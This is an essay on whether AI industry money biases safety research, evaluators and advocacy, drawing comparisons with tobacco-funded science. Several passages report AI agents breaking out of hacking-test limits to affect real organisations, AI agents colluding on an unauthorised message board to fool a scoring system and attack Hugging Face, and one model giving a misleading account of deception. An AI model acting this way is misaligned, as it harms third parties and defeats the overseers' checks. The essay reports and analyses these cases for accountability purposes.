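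Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and would not have wanted to find more incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records and found three. The search missed some records, and a request from METR, an outside evaluator, helped expose the gap when staff collecting material to share with METR found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found nothing else as serious.

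The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found further cases itself. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own study of these runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October. The main facts were already public by then, so this study is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to disclose bad news.

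Anthropic was less forthcoming about what the incidents meant. In a letter to Congress, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that includes the letter. Dario Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real computers, but not whether Claude should have noticed and stopped.

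Cigarette companies hid the results of their own research, and in this case Anthropic did nearly the opposite. But lawmakers deciding how to regulate the company received the interpretation that suited it, and a count of published incidents would not reveal that kind of bias.

### When companies judge their own risk

Since 2025 Anthropic has also published reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It has an obvious interest in finding that they couldn't. So far it has always rated the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) as low or very low. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, was one of the report's four main authors.

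METR has reviewed several of these judgements:

| Anthropic's report | Danger | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned models | Very low | Agreed |
| February 2026 | AI automating research | Very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| August 2026 | Misaligned models | Low | Agreed, but questioned the method |
| August 2026 | AI automating research | Low | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

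The harshest published review was of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, as the programmers in its own 2025 trial had been. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the work.

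METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field, suggested that the model was not capable enough. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have written this review, but a customer or official who read only the review's conclusion would have learned just that METR agreed with the company.

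In an August 2026 document, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered another disclosure in the same document more serious. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons had not covered its conversations with contractors. A company that was only advertising its safety would have left this out.

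The argument for the "low" rating is long and rests on many judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases it on eight main claims, including that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. The report includes a review by Claude, whose conflict of interest is at least as awkward as any human reviewer's.

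METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed it. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known that it existed.

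METR reached a stronger conclusion about automated research than Anthropic had. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its work "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and said the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

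The difference mattered because a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI, is one of the warning thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had said only that it "may imminently" do so, in the filing for its share sale.

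### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research who examined the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents took no payment from OpenAI. Redwood's main funder was Coefficient Giving, and METR had its own donors. OpenAI did give the investigators free use of its models to analyse the evidence, which would have cost about $400,000 at its normal prices.

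*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking skills, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the test was scored. The agents tried hard to fool the automatic scoring system, but the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. These findings fall between proof that the agents were plotting against humanity, which a donor who feared AI might have hoped for, and a contained technical failure, which OpenAI would have preferred.

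OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, including their written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Greenblatt called this an excellent precedent. But the agreement limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated. The investigators could not judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the break-in had spread or whether the company's planned fixes would work.

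Almost all the records came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators also could not run new tests on the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

The investigators' most useful criticism was of their own methods. Because they had so little time, they relied on OpenAI's models to read most of the records, and the main model they used had played a small part in the attack. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act so mildly that the investigators called its account substantially misleading, though they found no sign that it had done this on purpose.

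An honest investigation can still mislead if the company chooses the question. Outsiders learned a lot about why the agents attacked Hugging Face but very little about whether OpenAI had been negligent, which regulators and Hugging Face's lawyers would probably ask first. METR and Redwood later came closer to answering that question. One employee from each spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found new weaknesses, according to METR's list of updates.

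### How much these results can tell us

These cases are hard to reconcile with the crudest version of either accusation, that people with AI money get the findings they pay for. Open Philanthropy paid people who thought it was overestimating the danger. METR reported that AI slowed programmers down, and later told Anthropic that the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. Anthropic published accounts of break-ins by its own models weeks before filing to sell shares.

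But research can be heavily biased towards its funders and still produce a few findings against their interests. Of the 31 reviews of passive smoking by authors with tobacco ties, two concluded that it was harmful. Someone who cited only those two could have presented the industry as an open-minded sponsor. The AI cases are also hand-picked, and most are well known. Findings that embarrass a funder make news more easily than findings that please it, so a list of famous examples is likely to include too many embarrassing ones.

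We also can't see work that was never published. Four companies completed METR's study of internal agents, but under its terms a fifth could have joined, disliked the early results and withdrawn without public disclosure. When an AI safety researcher drops an awkward project, there is no record of it.

The funders had also chosen the field before the research had produced any findings. Open Philanthropy asked how likely an AI catastrophe was and gave prizes to people who argued that it was unlikely. A sceptic could win $50,000 for arguing about that danger, but not for showing that Open Philanthropy's money would do more good elsewhere.

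The results fit some bias toward reassurance better than a bias toward alarm. Critics openly attacked donors' beliefs about catastrophe, sometimes with funding from those donors. By contrast, in every review of an Anthropic risk rating, METR agreed that the risk was low, even when it thought the argument was poor. That may be because the risk really was low. Models released in 2025 and early 2026 did not cause a catastrophe, and METR had its own evidence that they lacked the necessary abilities. The harder case will come when a reviewer who depends on a company for access concludes that the risk is high, and the company has to decide whether to allow the review to be published.

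## Which work is funded or refused, and what insiders and critics report

Every finding in the last section came from a funded project. Funders also shape a field by what they turn down, but a refused project produces no paper to check for bias. Evidence about refusals has to come from counts of what researchers study, from people who were refused, and from insiders willing to talk.

### What companies and universities study

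For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published the papers between January 2020 and March 2025. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They split credit for joint papers, so OpenAI got half the credit for a paper if two of its four authors worked there.

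The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to harms from AI already in use, such as "misinformation" and "clinician". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

Those percentages exaggerate the neglect because they are shares of all generative AI research, most of which is not about safety. A rough calculation from the published totals suggests that about one in six safety papers dealt with one of these harms. The word search was also crude, since it counted "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, but would have missed a paper that mentioned only deepfakes.

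The rates for particular subjects differ more than the totals:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about inaccurate answers at twice the rate universities did, but about misinformation at only a third of the universities' rate. Companies may be studying the faults that cost them sales, since wrong answers annoy paying customers while misinformation mostly hurts other people. The numbers are small, though, as the companies published only about eight papers on misinformation. Neither group had published anything on the relationships people form with chatbots, although Character.ai already faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers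 to harm themselves.

Alignment research only partly resembles the tobacco industry's distraction research, which looked at causes of disease other than cigarettes. Alignment researchers study the product itself, and a finding that a model deceives people is bad news for the company that made it. If their work distracts anyone, it shifts attention from how companies sell their models to what the models might one day do on their own.

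Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. The university figures suggest that commercial incentives are not the whole explanation. Universities don't sell chatbots, but their share of papers on harms from AI in use was only two percentage points higher.

Access to data probably explains much of the rest. Only the companies have full records of their chatbots' conversations. A university researcher who wants to know whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier needs such records, but a company has good reason to withhold them because they could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company can therefore keep outsiders from studying a harm without refusing anyone a grant.

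The study reveals little about AI safety donors because Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, not by who funded them, and left out nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. They also had a stake in their conclusion that AI companies should disclose more, since they work for a project that promotes such disclosure.

### The group that Open Philanthropy turned down

The best-known complaint about a refusal comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy gave "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that it did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". PauseAI US is very small for the field, with three staff and a projected budget of $440,000. Coefficient's grant to Redwood in November 2025 was about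 83 times that budget.

Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest in 2023. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, owned Anthropic shares, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. But Elmore's post does not quote the reasons Open Philanthropy gave or cite any document showing its motive. One person who replied to Elmore offered a simpler explanation, that the two sides disagreed about how well a protest movement would work and how much safety research people can do inside AI companies.

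Elmore answered that effective altruists assume AI safety requires good relations with AI companies, and that most of their objections to a pause come from fear of losing access. This charge is more plausible than the one about serving Anthropic. It would apply even to a funder with no AI shares, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgements.

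Other people with AI wealth have supported PauseAI US. Elmore has named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as one of its funders. That fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and committees with the power to veto projects. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, records a further $200,000 grant in *PauseAI US* (2026). So a donor can own Anthropic shares and still fund a campaign that could lower their value. But Tallinn is one person, and his fund gave only about 6% of the money in the bulletin's 2025 figures. It expects to give under 2% in 2026, as larger donors expand.

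### What the funder says about its choices

Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog responded to such complaints in general terms in *lukeprog's quick takes*. lukeprog wrote that the organisation declines the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, for many reasons, and that a refusal alone does not reveal which reason applied. lukeprog also argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks comes from years of work behind the scenes, not from "splashy public communications". Someone who sincerely believes that would turn down a protest group whether or not Moskovitz owned Anthropic shares, but someone protecting Anthropic could give the same reason.

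Coefficient's staff have also blamed a shortage of promising applications. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, they wrote that this is the main reason most activities that would help have no significant project behind them. It cannot explain a case like Elmore's, in which somebody did ask for funding. The funder may also contribute to the shortage, since people seldom spend weeks on a proposal they expect a dominant funder to reject.

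In its October 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, sometimes declines opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. It estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last projects Good Ventures pays for. If that is right, useful work is going unfunded because one couple's foundation prefers not to support it.

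The estimate comes from an appeal to donors, who would like to hear that their money will go far. Part of the gap also depends on who gives the money, not on anyone's judgement of the work. A conservative think tank is more persuasive to conservatives if its money comes from conservatives, so the same grant does more good when somebody other than Moskovitz makes it. Coefficient's example of work that may not suit Good Ventures was some conservative groups working on AI policy. That looks more like concern about politics or reputation than an attempt to protect Anthropic.

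Transformer expected Anthropic's employees not to donate to PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous. It also expected them not to fund groups that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, had argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". If donors follow that advice, they will fund research on making AI safer but neglect research on whether to build it more slowly.

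### Testing the essay's predictions

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that makes the case for industrial selection begins with effective altruists who ranked AI safety among the most important causes. Some of them therefore took jobs at AI companies, became rich and have begun to donate. The next step in the argument is that groups that suit Anthropic grow faster than groups that want to restrict it. The essay's author considers this step the weakest, because it assumes that thousands of employees with different opinions will favour similar groups. Their colleagues, friends and financial advisers would have to influence them in similar ways. A reader pointed out that hiring had already made employees' views somewhat more alike, since Anthropic attracted people who believed in its approach, and the author agreed.

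The author lacked figures for the prediction that Anthropic shares will supply over 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years. As a rough baseline, the *ai safety funder bulletin* has estimates that add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, although it counts some money twice and leaves out the Future of Life Institute. If other funding stayed at the 2026 level, Anthropic's founders and staff would have to give about $1.2 billion a year to reach 40%. That is about 1% of what the founders' pledge was worth at the offering price, so the prediction could easily come true even if nearly all the money went to malaria, animals and other causes.

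It would not show bias, though. The more important prediction is that groups recommending binding limits on AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole. This too could happen for reasons unrelated to Anthropic, since Coefficient was turning down PauseAI US when Coefficient's money came overwhelmingly from Facebook. A better test would compare donors who own Anthropic shares with equally worried donors who do not. If the shareholders gave a much smaller share of their AI safety money to groups seeking binding limits, their Anthropic holdings would be a likely reason.

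The author also predicts that METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry, but concedes that METR could thrive or struggle for unrelated reasons.

Many employees cannot give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too early to check any of this properly, but their political donations offer an early hint. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees gave $186,000 to Alex Bores and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, the state legislators behind New York's and California's main AI safety laws. Those laws bind Anthropic, so the employees were not simply donating to avoid regulation. But the laws mainly require transparency, which costs a company much less than a halt to training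 would, and an advocacy group that Anthropic funds supported both politicians. The donations are therefore about as consistent with the essay's prediction as with the employees being sincere.

### Asking for more evidence

Another version of the charge that AI money buys reassurance concerns standards of proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that people who want governments to wait for strong evidence of harm can make that evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information, and often only a law will make them release it. If lawmakers require proof of harm before passing even a disclosure law, they may never get it, which was also the flaw in Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol.

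Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To show how similar the arguments sound, they print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the subject. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill.

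The exercise is clever but proves little, because people who were right to ask for more evidence would have used the same words, and Casper and colleagues were free to choose the quotations. They accept that the researchers and politicians who call for evidence-based AI policy are a varied group who do not always agree.

The evidence about undisclosed interests is stronger. In 2024 seventeen researchers published an article arguing that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before committing to far-reaching AI policies. The article did not mention that five of them had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

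Those five had interests in AI companies, but they did not promote their view through AI safety philanthropy. Casper and colleagues complain about industry influence on research in general, and their complaint is hard to reconcile with Strauss and colleagues'. Strauss's team thinks researchers pay too much attention to speculative dangers, whereas Casper's thinks policymakers pay too little attention to dangers that nobody has yet observed. Both teams want companies to release more information.

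### The case that the money buys alarm

Critics on the other side believe donors have paid to make the public and politicians afraid of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping the think tanks and nonprofits that warn about AI.

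The sum is believable as a total over several years, but the claim that the money created the distrust is weak. People have other reasons to dislike AI, including fear for their jobs and privacy, and a map of grants cannot show how worried they would have been without the grants. Sacks, who was a venture capitalist, had by April 2026 set up his own political fund to campaign on AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The newspaper also reported that critics accuse online AI safety campaigners of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Coefficient declined to comment. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

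*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) gave more specific evidence of influence. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary in Fortune (2023), critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from problems AI was already causing. Politico also suggested that this could benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

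The fellowships show how a donor can affect policy without influencing any research. A legislator with little time will rely on whoever in the office knows about AI, and Open Philanthropy was paying for some of those people. A donor who finds worried experts and places them near lawmakers gives their worry more influence. This is closer to selective sharing than to biased research. It would mislead lawmakers if experts with other views had no comparable access, but AI companies employ their own lobbyists.

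Some critics point to timing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Dario Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and that 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. But Amodei's warnings and Anthropic's funding rounds are both frequent, so some warnings would come shortly before a round by chance. The timing would mean more if warnings became more frequent before funding rounds and rarer afterwards, but two dates are not enough to show such a pattern.

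### Which came first, the fear or the shares?

The usual reply to the charge about alarm is that AI safety donors and researchers were worried long before AI shares were worth much. The dates mostly support this. Funders that existed before Anthropic, including Open Philanthropy, handled about 95% of the money in the bulletin's 2025 figures.

That percentage is not decisive, because a fund's age does not show when its donors became worried, and some funds, such as Longview Philanthropy, mainly direct other people's money. Tallinn, for example, started the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019, years after he had invested in DeepMind, so the fund's starting date does not show that he was worried about AI before he invested.

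The reply is also more convincing for Anthropic's early staff than for later ones. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 employees. Someone who joined in 2026 knew that the shares were likely to be valuable. Many recent employees may have worried about AI for years, but the date Anthropic was founded isn't evidence that they did.

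More importantly, the dates concern the belief that AI is dangerous, but the value of Anthropic's shares also depends on the belief that the best response is for a careful company to build the most powerful models itself. This second belief seems to have grown along with the company. According to the Forum essay, in 2022 Dario Amodei wanted Anthropic to build models close to the state of the art, but not to race ahead or build bigger ones than its rivals. By 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders. The company argues that if it held back alone, less responsible competitors would take its place. That may be correct, and its competitors did change the situation. But this conclusion also made its founders and staff rich, and not all of them held it in this form before they had the shares.

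The dates are good evidence that AI wealth did not create the fear of AI, but they do little to rule out that the wealth has influenced what frightened people are willing to do about it.

### Employees on their own shares

A reader asked Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, why he felt comfortable accepting shares when his work on how Claude should behave might one day lead him to conclude that the model was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, because employees with shares lose money when the company puts safety ahead of sales and could lose a great deal if it stopped competing to build advanced AI. He planned to accept the shares anyway, keep thinking about the issue, and give them up later if that seemed right.

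His reasons were partly charitable, since he could donate the money, but also included financial security, freedom in his career and perhaps raising children. He added that refusing the shares would not make him neutral, because an employee on a cash salary can also fear annoying people. Such an admission lets readers allow for the bias, though it does not remove it.

Another Anthropic employee disputed that the shares mattered much. This person had made a binding pledge to give half of them to charity and could not remember ever thinking about their value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. The employee thought friends and colleagues were a far stronger influence, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco might affect someone's opinions ten times as much as the shares.

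The employee also argued that giving up the shares would change little, because colleagues owned far more and would donate to similar causes. Even with no shares, the employee would have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is an odd defence, because it plays down one person's conflict of interest by pointing to the whole community's much larger one. A reader objected that people do not notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take these assurances on trust.

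### The researcher who left before his shares vested

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In a public resignation message that drew more than 115 million views, he warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

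Coxon no longer had any Anthropic shares, which seriously weakens the theory that insiders exaggerate the danger to raise the value of their shares. He did still own shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which could gain if his warning hurt Anthropic alone but would probably lose from the general slowdown he later supported. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves.

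His resignation shows only that he believed what he said. His account of Anthropic was milder than the headlines implied. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

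On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, connects them with the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The two sides agree on very little, as Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, describes:

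| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A "breach of trust": an investigation found that they broke rules on sensitive information | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Contact with outsiders | No details given | Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job; Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material |
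| Effect on other staff | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | They fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement |

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to protect some secrets, even from evaluators it invites in, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff. But its silence leaves colleagues unsure what the three did wrong, and people who are unsure what a rule forbids tend to avoid some things it allows.

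Even if the dismissals were entirely justified, they could make outside investigations less informative. METR depended on OpenAI's staff to explain the records of the hack. An employee who now receives a question from METR may send it to a lawyer or answer only what was asked. METR would still publish an honest report, but with less information to base it on.

### Hearing from people who stay silent

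Some people in AI safety are willing to criticise AI companies, which is evidence against the claim that AI money has silenced all talk of catastrophe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July 2026 statement asking the government to slow their own companies down.

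But most of this criticism carries little risk for the critic. Adler had left OpenAI and was talking about a different company. The statement had more than a thousand signatories and concerned the whole industry. Nolan's account of strains within Anthropic relies on three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Talking to an evaluator about a particular incident at one's own employer seems riskier, and Korbak says he lost his job for doing so. If AI wealth is keeping people quiet, they are more likely to be withholding accounts of specific failures at specific companies than views on whether AI is dangerous.

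The number of people who speak out does not show how many stay silent. If 50 researchers learn something embarrassing about a company that pays them and one in ten says so, the public hears five accounts. It would also hear five if only five researchers had learned anything and all of them had spoken. One well-documented case can prove that people can suffer for speaking out, but even a hundred cases would not show how many others stayed silent to avoid the same treatment.

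Testimony is least useful for detecting how funders select researchers, because the researchers they select may have seen nothing improper. The scientists whom the Council for Tobacco Research funded mostly held accurate opinions about cigarettes, and their work still helped the tobacco companies. A researcher with a grant from an Anthropic employee could likewise truthfully report that no donor had ever interfered. Applicants who were turned down could describe the selection, but most of them do not know why they were rejected.

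## Rules meant to keep funders away from findings

A rule can stop a funder from altering results and still leave the funder free to choose the researchers, choose the questions or withhold unwelcome findings. At the Council for Tobacco Research, for example, the outside scientists on the board could choose only among the proposals it received, and they had no say over the lawyers' special projects. To be independent, the board would have needed the power to commission the experiments the tobacco companies least wanted, and money the companies could not withdraw.

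### A sponsor on each side

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set up the Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit, in 1980 to research the harm done by exhaust. Each side normally pays about half of the institute's core budget. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom Richard Nixon had ordered fired.

| What a funder might control | Council for Tobacco Research (ordinary grants) | Health Effects Institute |
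|---|---|---|
| Results | Scientists wrote up their own work | Scientists write up their own work, and a committee that did not choose the study reviews it |
| Researchers | Outside scientists advised a director whom the industry had appointed | A separate committee of outside scientists runs a competition |
| Questions | Applicants proposed their own | The institute consults its sponsors and others, sets a plan and asks for proposals that fit it |
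| Silence | Publication was up to each scientist | The institute publishes all results, including those that show no effect |

Having two sponsors probably matters as much as having two committees. The EPA needs evidence that will support its rules in court, while vehicle makers would save money under looser rules. A study slanted toward one would give the other a reason to complain or stop paying.

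The institute's best-known test concerned fine particles, which come from engines, power stations and other sources. In 1993 Harvard researchers who had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities reported a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it tightened its limits in 1997. Industry groups, including vehicle makers, opposed the limits, and critics demanded the raw data, which Harvard had promised to keep confidential. Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent check.

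The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team audited the records, repeated the calculations and tested other explanations for the deaths. In 2000 it confirmed the link between pollution and deaths, which meant that vehicle makers had helped pay for a study that strengthened the case for regulating them. Three years later the institute published a correction that the EPA had less reason to welcome, because it roughly halved an estimate of how much a rise in daily pollution increases deaths. The institute's funded researchers had relied on a statistical program's default settings, which were not precise enough.

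An AI version of the institute would need a second sponsor that is harmed when AI companies are careless, such as a government or an insurer. It would also need AI companies to give it access to their unreleased models, since it could not buy those as the institute can buy a truck to measure the exhaust.

### What a third party does for a funder's reputation

An intermediary can also make a funder look better without making the research more independent. In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged it $1 billion over 12 years. *The UK public’s trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* (2024), by researchers at the University of Bath and elsewhere, tested how this arrangement affected public trust.

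In October 2020 the researchers surveyed 1,580 UK adults. Each read about one of three organisations, chosen at random: Philip Morris, the Foundation, or Cancer Research UK, a charity that takes no tobacco money. The descriptions came from the organisations' websites, and the one for the Foundation left out who funded it. Participants then rated the competence and honesty of the organisation's scientists, the findings, and whether the organisation would use them for the public's benefit.

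Philip Morris scored lowest and Cancer Research UK highest, with the Foundation about a third of the way up between them. The researchers then told the people who had read about the Foundation where its money came from, and asked them to rate again. Ratings for honesty, findings and use fell slightly, and the rating for competence did not change significantly.

The gap between Philip Morris and the Foundation does not isolate the effect of the intermediary, because a body named after a smoke-free world would probably sound better than a cigarette company no matter who paid for it. The second round of questions provides more direct evidence, but people who answer the same question twice may guess what the researchers expect.

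The small drop is a reason for caution about disclosure, the most common safeguard. Disclosure also depends on readers being suspicious of the funder. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on philosophers with AI industry money, supports an open letter asking journals to require disclosure, but points out that disclosure means little to colleagues who share the funder's outlook. An AI safety researcher who reads that a donor worried about AI paid for a paper may see no reason to discount its findings.

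### Who may pay an AI evaluator

METR has one of the strictest published funding rules in AI safety. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". But it accepts what it calls significant free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR now refuses donations from all employees of frontier AI companies, but it used to be more flexible. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier appeal for donations, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to their gifts within limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the gifts below half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it was usually much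 stricter in practice. METR can afford its current rule because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* for August 2026, but a poorer evaluator would find the rule much harder to adopt.

The ban applies to employees but not to other shareholders, even those who own far more shares. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. The rule makes sense if METR mainly wants to avoid taking money from people whose work it judges, but it does less to keep out donors who would lose money if METR's findings led to strict limits on AI.

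AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, has a similar policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that it refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free credits for using models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not audit themselves (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

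Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies and relies on disclosure and control over what it publishes. Its *Our funding* page lists paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients.

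Even so, most of Epoch's income is charitable. The donations of $70,000 or more for which it discloses amounts total about $50 million, and roughly 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch also invests some of its money in shares of AI and chip companies, reasoning that the gains would come when its work matters most. A rapid advance in AI would therefore probably make Epoch richer, and Epoch publishes figures that investors can use to judge how fast AI is advancing.

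| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | None from frontier companies |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier companies | None from executives |
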